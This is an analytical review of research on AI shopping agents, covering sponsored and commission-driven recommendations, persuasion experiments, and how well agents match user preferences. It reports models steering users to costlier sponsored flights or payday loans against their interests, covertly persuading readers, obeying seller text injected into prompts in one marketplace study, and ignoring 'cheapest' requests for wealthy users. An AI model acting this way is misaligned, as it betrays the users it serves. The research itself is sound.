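The most effective request combined the table credited in the paper's title with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The instruction worked nearly as well without the table, and nobody tested the table alone. The result is therefore closer to the one from ACES, where telling the model that the user was price sensitive greatly reduced the influence of the shop's endorsement. A customer who cares about more than price would do better to ask the model to disregard sponsorship, which worked almost as well and doesn't force it to choose the cheapest option. All of these requests depend on the customer suspecting that there is a sponsor.

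### What a commission adds to a sales message

Liu built TourMart so that a travel company could measure how much its assistant steers customers towards products that pay more commission. A small Qwen model, which was told about the commission, wrote messages recommending packages of flights and hotels. A second model, playing the traveller, read either the message or a plain list of facts about the same package, then rated how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seemed. A fixed rule turned those ratings into a decision to accept or reject. In the main setting, a message could change the package's perceived value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget, or $100 on a $2,000 budget.

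Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 points when a larger Qwen model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when a Llama model did. The Llama result wasn't statistically significant, but a run with 270 pairs gave a significant effect of 3.0 points.

Liu suggests that a company could report the Qwen figure as 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That goes too far, because the test used only packages that the traveller was already close to accepting or rejecting. A company's ordinary customers would include many whose minds no message could change. The sales message also differed from the list of facts in both its persuasive language and the writer's knowledge of the commission, so the comparison can't separate their effects. TourMart also includes messages from an assistant that aims for customer satisfaction, and comparing the sales messages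 with those would better isolate the effect of the commission. No real travellers took part, so the numbers measure how one model's sales talk affects another model.

### Is it irrational to obey the operator?

A human travel agent who sells a customer an expensive flight to earn a commission knows the prices, but the customer is wrong about whom the agent works for. Economists call the party an agent serves its principal. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) applies this idea to AI systems that act for people in digital markets. A model on a booking website has at least two possible principals, the company and the customer, and it can serve one well and the other badly without reasoning incorrectly.

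A travel blogger raises roughly this objection in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a response to Wu and colleagues. The blogger argues that the experiment shows that models follow instructions, which is good for safety, not that ChatGPT or Claude is steering its own users. The blogger adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthy customer might gladly pay extra for a better airline.

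The point about instructions is largely right and explains the main result well, but the point about airlines is weaker. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsored and unsponsored airlines at random from the same list, so the better airline was equally likely to be the cheaper or the more expensive one. A preference for good airlines could justify recommending the more expensive, sponsored flight on some trips, but not on most.

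Obedience also doesn't explain several of the other results. A website earns nothing by recommending a flight that the customer can't afford, so a model that does this serves neither the company nor the customer. A model weighing the company's income against the customer's money should respond to the size of the commission. On a $1,350 fare, a 1% commission earns the website $13.50 and a 20% commission earns it $270, while the customer loses about $750 in both cases. GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically at 1% and 20%, which is more consistent with following the word "favour" than with trying to increase the company's profits.

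Wu and colleagues also added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests, while keeping the instruction about sponsors. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though often still more than a customer would want. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Some inconsistency is understandable because the two instructions conflict, but an operator who added the sentence to protect customers would not expect it to increase sponsored recommendations.

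The payday-loan result is the clearest failure, because the operator had asked the model to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A high-cost loan is unlikely to benefit someone who has just gambled away their savings, as one of the users had, so promoting one goes beyond what the operator asked for. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same instruction and almost never promoted the lenders, so a model can follow an operator's wishes and still use its own judgement about harm.

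A sponsored recommendation fails the standard of fidelity to the user, but it isn't by itself evidence of irrationality. The harm depends on what the user does next. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that a model's choice of product isn't the same as a person's realized gain or loss. A customer who sees both fares may ignore the advice, while one who delegated the whole purchase may pay an extra $750 without seeing the cheaper flight.

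Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argues in an issue brief that companies that train and deploy agents should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, like a fiduciary's. They should act in users' best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. Under such a duty, the operator could no longer choose whose interests a shopping agent puts first. Until such a duty exists, whether a model obeys its operator is a poor test of how well it reasons, and comparing models with people would require human travel agents given the same instructions.

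### Advertising in commercial chatbots

The largest chatbot companies say they keep advertising separate from the model's answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Maier and colleagues. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the arrangements as of May. Advertisements could appear below ChatGPT's responses for eligible users of the free version and the cheaper Go plan, but not on other paid plans. OpenAI said it labels them clearly and that they don't influence the answers. Advertisers bid in an auction that gives weight to how well an advertisement fits the conversation, and personalized advertisements may also draw on the user's past chats.

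In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues, citing an independent audit, still described ChatGPT's advertisements as below the response and separate from the generated text. Google shows advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft sells advertisements in Copilot and keeps them separate from the unpaid response.

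The experiment with the Mumbai flights differed from all of this because the model's instructions included the sponsor's interests. A ChatGPT user is more likely to see a labelled advertisement under an honest answer than to get a paid recommendation. But OpenAI's promise covers only its own chatbot, and a travel site or shop that builds an assistant on the same models writes its own instructions. Pouryousef and colleagues also counted 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and chat apps. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that each company should have to prove that its own chatbot puts users first.

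## Who is easier to persuade, a model or a person?

Short cues such as "best seller" are the only sales talk that researchers have tested on both models and people in the same shop. In other experiments, either sellers try to persuade a model that is shopping for a user, or a model tries to persuade a human shopper. Both can work, but the results vary widely with the model and the tactic.

### Rewriting a product page

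Besbes and colleagues tested longer sales talk in the ACES shop by changing a product's description. For each of the eight product categories, they ran 200 trials with each of three models to see how often the model bought each product. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once, and had another model, acting as the seller, rewrite its description. They gave the seller model the product's features and every competitor's market share, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same positions, so only the description had changed.

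On average, the product with the new description gained 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But 18 of the 24 rewrites made no significant difference. The other six, two for each model, raised the product's share by 9 to 24 points, including 21.8 for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini. If the averages weight each category equally, those two rewrites account for nearly all of each model's average gain.

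A rewrite costs a seller almost nothing, so it is worth trying for a one-in-four chance of a large gain. But the models didn't necessarily make a mistake. The seller model worked from a list of the product's features, so the new description may have included something useful that the old one left out. Clearer descriptions might also sell more to people, but Besbes and colleagues didn't test that. They changed only one description at a time. If all eight sellers rewrote theirs, much of the advantage could disappear.

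### Lies and hidden instructions

In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market of restaurants and contractors, Bansal and colleagues had some sellers use false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors, and text that tried to give the customer's assistant new instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the most forceful instructions. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and a small Qwen model sent all their payments to the business whose text contained such instructions. False credentials and popularity claims also swayed gpt-oss-20b and the Qwen model.

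PaymentsJournal's *Agentic AI Is Still Prone to Human-Type Mistakes* concludes that the marketing tactics that influence human shoppers also worked on the agents, which is true of the two small models. However, the most damaging tactic was text telling the buyer to forget their plans and pay at once, which would hardly ever work on a person. It can work on a language model because the model receives the seller's text and the user's request in the same prompt, and can mistake the seller's text for the user's request.

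A low price can also persuade a model. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips in total and bought an "obviously fake" deal on 37% of them. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

The 37% depends on which nine models Manic chose, so the gap between Claude Opus and the rest is more informative. How bad the figure is also depends on what made the deal fake. Someone who pays a shop that doesn't exist loses the whole payment, while someone who buys a $40 kettle falsely advertised as reduced from $80 may still get a decent kettle at an ordinary price.

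Manic is a consultant who helps companies prepare their websites for AI agents and hosts a podcast on the subject, No Hacks. Consultants like Manic benefit from public interest in how agents shop, so this test, like Visa's benchmark, needs independent replication. It is a useful warning that some models fall for bad offers, but it can't show that they fall for them more often than people do.

The result also shows a limit of dominance tests. In the ACES price tests, the right choice was always the cheapest of eight identical products. A model that always bought the cheapest listing would pass all of these tests but would also fall for every fake bargain. Some ACES models wrongly dismissed a slightly lower price as a display error, but a shopper needs some of that suspicion when a price is too good to be true.

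Fake shops can also reach people through a chatbot. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site, such as one impersonating a real retailer, in 15% of its answers, compared with 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, and only 9% warned the user against it.

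### A chatbot that sells books

The chatbots in those cases were not told to sell anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when they are. They preregistered both experiments, which are the e-book experiments that TourMart summarizes. The 2,012 participants were regular e-book readers in the US. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive free. A random fifth of the books were sponsored.

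Participants used either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often they chose a sponsored book and their average score for detecting the promotion. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
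|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference on its own. Nearly all of the increase from 22.4% to 61.2% came from the instruction to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

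The models rarely made false claims. They praised the sponsored books almost every time, wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others, and often tailored the pitch to the reader. They also played down the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly, and these two techniques were the best predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book. Praise didn't predict it, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received some. The researchers didn't vary the techniques separately, so it isn't certain that playing down the other books caused the choices.

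The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. If it was real, it cut the odds of choosing a sponsored book by about 21%. In ACES, the label cut the odds by 13% to 23%, depending on the model. The comparison is rough because the people also got a warning and a sales pitch, but it doesn't suggest that models are much warier of sponsorship than people are.

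To test whether the readers were worse off, Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the chosen book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people, since most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

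The evidence for that is fairly weak. The swap detects a loss only if the book's value to the reader drops from above $1 to below it. Someone steered away from a book they valued at $6 and towards one they valued at $2 would keep the book either way. Most participants preferred a dollar to their book, so most weren't keen on it. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of five or six percentage points. Everyone decided before reading the book, with the sales pitch still fresh in their minds.

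The experiment doesn't show that persuasion did harm, either. The sponsored books were a random selection from those that matched the reader's request, so many probably suited the reader about as well as the alternatives, and a reader steered from one good thriller to another loses little.

### Paying more for a T-shirt

In an experiment they describe in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Zac and Gal gave each of 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget.

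People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The version instructed to steer shoppers raised spending the most, by just over €1 on average. It told one shopper who wanted a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one would last longer and might save money in the long run. The products had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups, so Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality.

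People spent more with ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, even though neither had instructions to increase spending. Zac and Gal explain that Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. If so, people may have spent more because of which products the chatbots listed, regardless of how they described them. The chatbots don't seem to have charmed the participants, who trusted them less than search and found the task harder. In the e-book experiments, people were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page.

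The finding about spending is more convincing than the one about quality. An average rating doesn't show whether a shirt fits its buyer and can be a poor guide to how long the shirt will last. With about 66 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Some participants may also have been happy to pay an extra euro for a brand they liked.

### Persuaded or fooled?

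These results don't show whether models or people are easier to persuade, because they measure different things. The 61% for people is the share who chose a free sponsored book after talking to a model that was promoting it, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The 37% for models is how often they bought something they should have avoided. The ACES gains of 3 to 6 points are the average effect of changing one product's description on a page of eight.

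The persuader's skill matters too. The e-book readers faced some of the strongest models of early 2026 in a live conversation, while the ACES models saw a fixed description. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models haggled over people's real belongings, and people represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, those with worse outcomes didn't notice. A model that resists a small company's sales bot might therefore be persuaded by a stronger one.

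Being persuaded isn't always irrational. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, an assistant asked a simulated customer one question about their preferences, and a second model used the answer to recommend one of two products. In one condition, the assistant had to ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and leave out the competitor's. For example, if the sponsored headphones were more comfortable, the competitor's were better in some other way, and battery life was equal, the assistant might ask whether comfort or battery life mattered more. A customer who cared most about the competitor's advantage could truthfully answer "comfort" and be recommended the wrong headphones.

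Compared with a neutral question, the one-sided question raised the sponsored product's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%. It had the same 30-point effect on a simple statistical rule that updated its estimate of the customer's preferences from the answer. The recommenders made the best choice they could from the answer to a misleading question, and a careful human shop assistant who heard only that answer might have recommended the same product. Telling the AI assistant only that the platform would benefit from a sponsored sale didn't change its recommendations.

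### A matched test

A fair comparison would show the same products and seller messages to three groups. In the first, people would shop alone. In the second, a model would shop for one of those people, using a description of what that person wants. In the third, the model would read the pages and advise the person, who could also look at the pages before deciding. Much of the groundwork exists, since Cherep and colleagues have adapted a human decision task for models, and MIT Media Lab's ABxLab can turn any existing website into an experiment.

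The people and the models need to choose according to the same preferences, so participants could rate the features they care about before the experiment. They should also receive whatever they or the model buys, and any money left over, so that a bad choice leaves them worse off.

Some of the seller messages should give buyers a good reason to change their choice. One could be a true and relevant fact, another an uninformative boast, and a third a false claim that the rest of the page contradicts. Suppose the true fact moves people's choices by 10 points and a model's by 40, while the false claim moves people's by 10 and the model's by 5. The model would be easier than people to persuade with the true fact and harder to mislead with the false claim, but an average across all the messages would hide this difference.

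The researchers should also vary the cost of following a bad message, perhaps from $1 to $10, because a shopper who is careless over $1 may be careful over $10. They should choose products that people and models pick about equally often when there is no message. Otherwise, one group's choices might have little room to change, as with the digital twins in the decoy experiments.

The third group would show whether a model's advice protects people. The model might recognize a false claim and warn the shopper, or it might repeat the claim and make it more believable. If the false claim moved people by 20 points when they shopped alone and by 5 when they had advice, the advice would have protected them. If the claim moved them by 30 points with advice, they would have been better off without the advice. In a fourth group, the operator would instruct the model to favour the seller, which would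 show how much of that protection remains.

The experiment would need only roughly 1,600 choices from each group, 800 with a given message and 800 without it, to distinguish reliably between a 10-point effect and a 20-point effect. It would need somewhat more if each person made many choices. For comparison, the 30 people in the ABxLab study made 1,500 choices in total.

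## Do models choose what the particular user would want?

An agent can buy something its user doesn't like even when no seller or operator is trying to influence it. This can happen even if the agent compares prices correctly, ignores page order and isn't swayed by any sales pitch.

### Two watches at the same price

Suppose two fitness watches cost $200 each. The first runs for 12 days on a charge and weighs 62 grams, while the second runs for 2 days and weighs 30 grams. A hiker would pay $10 for each extra day of battery life and $1 for each gram saved. For the hiker, the first watch's longer battery life is worth $100 and the second's lower weight is worth $32, so the first watch is better by $68. A runner would pay $2 for each extra day and $2 for each gram saved. For the runner, the same differences are worth $20 and $64, so the second watch is better by $44.

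Neither watch dominates the other, and an agent that always bought the first would pass any consistency test. That choice would be right for the hiker and wrong for the runner, so nobody could tell from the purchase alone whether the agent chose well. Knowing that the user asked for "a good watch" wouldn't help, because either of them might ask for that. People leave most of their preferences out of such requests, sometimes because they don't know, for example, how much battery life varies until they see the options.

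Models rarely choose the wrong product when the user states a requirement that they can check on the page. In another ACES test, Besbes and colleagues asked models for a product that was within a budget, pink or from a named brand, and made sure that only one product qualified. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. Choosing is harder when the user states only a general priority or no preference.

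### One sentence about the user

The agents in the main ABxLab experiments had no information about the user. Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a one-sentence description of the user. Some descriptions made an attribute more important ("The user is on a tight budget") and others made one less important ("The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts").

When the sentence described a user who highly valued experts' recommendations, the agents chose the nudged product almost every time and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. When it described a user who distrusted experts, the nudge lost nearly all its effect and occasionally made the agents less likely to choose the product. The descriptions about price and ratings had similar effects, with the agents responding mainly to the named attribute and much less to the others.

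The agents were right to change their choices in these directions, but probably went too far. Someone on a tight budget still cares whether the headphones break, and a model that always picks the cheaper product treats saving 50 cents the same as saving $20. However, the sentence didn't specify how much the user would give up to save money. A human assistant given the same sentence might also have picked the cheaper headphones, but no people took part in this version.

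In ACES, the sentence about price sensitivity also reduced how much the models would pay for a better rating. The price increase that Claude Sonnet 4 would accept for a rating 0.1 higher fell from about 32% to about 4%. It fell from 64% to 5% for GPT-4.1 and from 34% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a $20 lamp, Claude would pay about 75 cents extra for the better rating, down from about $6.50. The models still gave ratings some weight, but many people who call themselves price sensitive would presumably pay an amount somewhere in between. A user who wants that would probably do better to give a figure, such as "I'd pay up to $3 more for a better-reviewed lamp".

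### Wishes spread across a conversation

A real shopper may state some wishes in the request, have others recorded in an account profile, and mention the rest only when asked. Du, Li and Zhang (2026), who work at the online marketplace Shopee, reproduced this situation in *EComAgentBench* with 662 tasks built from real Amazon products and reviews. The tasks have about ten requirements on average. Six are in the request, some only implied. Two are in a profile the agent can look up, and the simulated user reveals the other two only if the agent asks about them.

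The agent can make up to 100 tool calls, including ten questions to the user, and must recommend one product. It passes if it finds the product the researchers had in mind or another that meets every requirement. The table gives each model's pass rate and the share of requirements it met from each source.

| Model | Passed | Request | Profile | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
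| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

The pass mark is strict. A model that met each of ten requirements 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 35% of tasks, though a real customer might be happy with nine of the ten. Some failures were also unfinished tasks rather than bad recommendations. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't finish 15% of its tasks. It succeeded on about two-thirds of the tasks it did finish, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher.

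Every model met more of the requirements stated in the request than of those it had to get from the user's profile or by asking a question. Nearly all the models looked up the profile, so Du and colleagues conclude that they mainly had difficulty using the information rather than finding it. The average pass rate fell from 51.8% when the request implied at most one requirement to 27.2% when it implied three or more, while adding explicitly stated requirements had no such effect. A model is therefore more likely to miss that a user needs a charger with a dim light if the user says only that it is for a bedside table than if the user asks for a dim light.

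Asking questions helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.4 asked something in every task, usually near the start, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 asked in no more than a fifth of tasks. Yet they met nearly the same share of the requirements that users revealed only when asked. Claude must often have met those requirements without knowing about them. This was easier than it would be in real shopping, because the researchers drew all of a task's requirements from the features of a single product, so a product that met the known requirements often met the unknown ones too. Visa's benchmark doesn't give credit for requirements met by luck, although the customer benefits from them just as much.

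### Dearer flights for richer users

An agent with access to a user's email can learn a lot about the user without asking. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with this information in 325,000 runs with 13 models. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, invented 32 users, all called Alex, half of them wealthy and half struggling financially. They balanced job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood between the two groups.

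In the flight test, the agent searched the same 200 flights from Denver to Chicago for every user and recommended five. Prices ranged from $91 to $883. When the agents could look up the user's details, the flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to poorer ones, the largest gap of any model. The gap was $107 for GPT-5 and $92 for GPT-5.5. The health insurance Claude recommended to wealthy users also cost $284 more per month than the insurance it recommended to poorer ones.

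Unlike the models that recommended sponsored flights to Mumbai, these agents weren't told to sell anything. The flight gap clearly came from financial information. When the agents couldn't see that information, the gap was between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. Hiding the user's job, rather than their finances, raised Claude's gap to $224.

Giving an agent less to read didn't always help, either. When Claude had to rely on the user's inbox, the gap was $59 if it could open all ten emails but $248 if it could open only two. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models with limited access concentrate on financial emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of such runs.

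Whether this is personalisation or error depends on the request. The $198 is an average over four requests, for a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight and a flight under $200. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that an agent following stated preferences would treat identical requests identically. But someone who says "Find me a flight" hasn't stated how much comfort is worth to them, so the agent has to guess. Richer people can more easily afford comfort, so they may want a more expensive suggestion.

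Guessing from a user's wealth which flight they want is still risky. Many wealthy people are happy in economy on a short flight, and someone who sends an agent to book a trip may not expect it to consider their income. The agent could ask, or put a cheap flight and a comfortable one at the top of the list. Because the users were fictional, the experiment can't show how often the guess would have been right.

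When a user asks for the cheapest flight, the model doesn't need to guess the user's preferences, because the cheapest flights are the same for everyone. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. The models rarely mentioned that they had considered anything other than price. Judged by whether the model chooses what the user wants, recommending a more expensive flight is an error, whatever the user's income.

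The size of the error is less certain. The researchers write that users who ask for the cheapest option receive one that costs $208 more than the cheapest, but $208 is the difference between two groups' averages. A list of five could also have started with the $91 flight and followed it with expensive ones, and an attentive user would then lose nothing. An agent that bought the flight itself would have to choose one of the five.

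Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on the request for the cheapest flight, with a gap of only $20, and GPT-5's gap was $21. Claude's overall gap therefore comes mostly from other requests. If its gap was close to zero for flights under $200, as it was for most of the capable models, it must have averaged nearly $400 when the user asked for any flight or the most comfortable one. So Claude mainly used wealth to infer preferences the user hadn't stated. Gemini's gap was larger for the cheapest flight than its average of $177 over all four requests, which looks much more like a failure to follow instructions.

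A price limit seems to protect users better than the word "cheapest", although it didn't eliminate the gap for Gemini. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that models may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford comfortably. A limit of $200 is harder to reinterpret. OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

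### Can a model stand in for one person?

A person's own decisions should be a better guide to what they want than their wealth. *Preference Is Not Permission* describes a test of this for one preference, how much a user lets an agent do without asking. Fifteen people each imagined being a shopper with a given history and judged whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy. They might, for instance, consider a shoe that suited the shopper perfectly but couldn't be returned.

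The 16 models in the test often bought when these people would have wanted them to ask first, even when the models reported that important product information was missing. The people disagreed with one another, but in fairly predictable ways. Given 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple statistical model predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. It did better than any combination of language model and prompt the researchers tried. But what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, so an agent might have to learn a user's limits separately for each kind of purchase.

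Imitating a whole person is harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues compared people with their digital twins, models prompted with a lot of personal information about them. The comparison covered 164 outcomes in 19 studies, which included the decoy and default tests. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Adding the personal information made the model only modestly more accurate.

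Most of those outcomes weren't purchases, and people don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how accurate any twin can be. But the evidence from shopping is no more encouraging. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites earlier research in which a baseline model imitated real shoppers with 11.86% accuracy and the models tended to buy more than the shoppers did. Exact imitation is a demanding test because a shopper on a web page can do many different things next. An agent can buy the right watch without predicting every click, but it has to account for how this buyer differs from others, and the twins were weak at that.

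Models may imitate people poorly partly because they overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predict people's choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would follow the average payout more closely than they do. Cherep and colleagues cite this as one of several early signs that models misjudge human decisions. Newer models may be more accurate, but GPT-4.1's twins later showed no decoy effect where people did.

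This assumption could cause problems for an agent that learns from a user's past purchases. Suppose a user has paid for express delivery ten times because the shop preselected it and they never noticed. An agent that treats every purchase as deliberate would infer that the user values speed and keep paying for express delivery. A human assistant might make the same mistake, since Liu and colleagues also found that people tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their choices.

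### When everyone gets the same watch

A model that can't distinguish between its users may buy much the same thing for all of them. To see how this would affect sales, Besbes and colleagues had each model shop 1,000 times in each ACES category for a "typical person", changing only the products' positions. If all purchases went through one model, a product's market share would be the share of trials in which the model chose it.

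Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of fitness watch trials, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An even split among the eight watches would have been 12.5%. In some categories, the models mostly chose a few products and never bought others, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers. The team's later poster reports that newer models also differ in their choices and may concentrate on a few products, but it gives no market shares.

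Reusens and colleagues expect AI agents to make demand more uniform, because models tend to reproduce average patterns in their training data and because developers use similar data and methods. The ACES results only partly support this. Each model concentrated its choices on certain products, but the models differed so much from one another that a market with several popular agents would be less uniform than a market with one.

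ACES doesn't show that models concentrate purchases more than people do, either. People favor some products too, and the researchers had no data on how people would choose among the same eight products. They also gave the model the same request every time. A thousand requests from different people would have led to more varied choices, at least if those people had described what they wanted.

The variety that remained in ACES was of no use to buyers. Nothing about the user changed from one trial to the next, so only the products' positions and chance could decide who got the Fitbit. Variety is valuable when it matches differences in taste. Suppose 60 hikers and 40 runners with the preferences described earlier each want one of the two $200 watches:

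- **The right watch for each buyer:** nobody loses anything.
- **The first watch for everyone:** the 40 runners are each $44 worse off, for a total loss of $1,760.
- **A random watch for each buyer:** half of the hikers lose $68 and half of the runners lose $44, for an average total of $2,920.

Recommending the same watch to everyone is therefore better than recommending watches at random, but worse than finding out which users run and choosing accordingly. Ignoring such differences matters little when tastes hardly differ, as may be true of staplers, and more when a product has to suit a particular body, home or hobby. Using different assistants wouldn't necessarily give people better matches, because runners don't choose an assistant based on which watches it recommends.

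When agents all choose the same product, they can also change what is on sale. If they send all 100 buyers to the first watch, the maker of the second sells nothing and may stop making it. Then even a runner who specifically asks the agent for a 30-gram watch won't be able to buy one. The second watch also never collects the reviews that might have led an agent to choose it. All three ACES models favoured products with more reviews, so an early lead could keep growing even if the leading watch suited only 60% of buyers.

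## What can experiments on model purchases show, and what can they not?

Researchers can give a model the same shopping task thousands of times and change only one detail, which is impossible with a person who remembers the last attempt. They can therefore measure precisely how that detail changes the model's choices. It is much harder to establish whether the model shops better than a person.

### What random assignment establishes

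Experiments such as ACES assign "best seller" labels to products at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of the label itself. A shop's sales records can't show this effect, because the labelled products may sell well for other reasons.

That estimate applies to one model with one prompt and one set of products. In ACES, telling the model in one sentence that the user was price sensitive removed nearly all the influence of the shop's endorsement. The estimates with and without that sentence are both valid, but neither measures the effect of endorsements on models in general.

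Random assignment also can't separate the effects of things that change together. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) compared two ways of getting a laptop recommendation from the open model Llama-70B, one of which had the model list candidates before choosing. The scores differed by 16.9 percentage points, but the listing method also made extra calls to the model and extracted its answers differently, so a recognizable recommendation could lose marks under one method but not the other. The paper therefore warns against taking the gap as reliable evidence that listing candidates improves the advice.

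The same problem could arise within a single prompt, because changing a product's price might also change what a model infers about features the prompt leaves out. Suppose a prompt gives only the price and rating of some headphones, and the researchers raise the price from $40 to $80. The model may infer that the $80 headphones sound better. If it buys them only slightly less often, the researchers could wrongly conclude that price itself has little effect on its choices. Describing the sound quality in the prompt would help, but no prompt can describe every feature.

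An effect close to zero can be misleading too. Suppose a model always buys the product it sees first, and the researchers show each pair in both orders. The model buys each product half the time, just as it would if it were indifferent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* warns that this can affect any test based on choices. In ABxLab, for example, GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the first product, and a lower price had an effect of −0.9 points. Price didn't influence its purchases in that test, but the model might still have recognized the better deal if asked about each product separately.

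### Consistent people with different tastes

Suppose 100 people choose between two pairs of headphones. Every time they are asked, the same 55 take the cheaper pair and the other 45 take the more expensive pair, perhaps because they like the colour. The gap is 10 points, so a lower price appears to have a small effect. For a model that always takes the cheaper pair, the gap is 100 points. The table compares these people and the model with a group of people who choose almost at random.

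| Chooser | Average price effect | Chance of making the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 55 people always buy the cheaper pair, 45 always buy the other | 10 points | 100% |
| 100 people each buy the cheaper pair 55% of the time | 10 points | about 50% |
| One model always buys the cheaper pair | 100 points | 100% |

The people in the first row are as consistent as the model. The gap between 10 and 100 points arises only because the people differ from one another, while the model makes the same choice every time. The people in the second row are much less consistent than those in the first, but their average effect is the same.

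The ABxLab results can't distinguish between these two groups of people, because the 30 participants together completed each trial only once and nobody faced exactly the same choice twice. The GARP experiments avoid this problem by scoring each person's choices separately, so people could do well on GARP even though their tastes differed.

Cherep and colleagues also averaged the effects of order, rating, price and nudges into one measure of sensitivity. It was about 7 points for people and ranged from about 13 to 31 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, mainly because it responded to ratings, prices and nudges. GPT-4.1 Nano responded to almost nothing except order, and its score, calculated from the published effects, is about 23. If higher sensitivity is treated as a flaw, a model that usually buys the better-rated product looks worse than one that buys the first product it sees.

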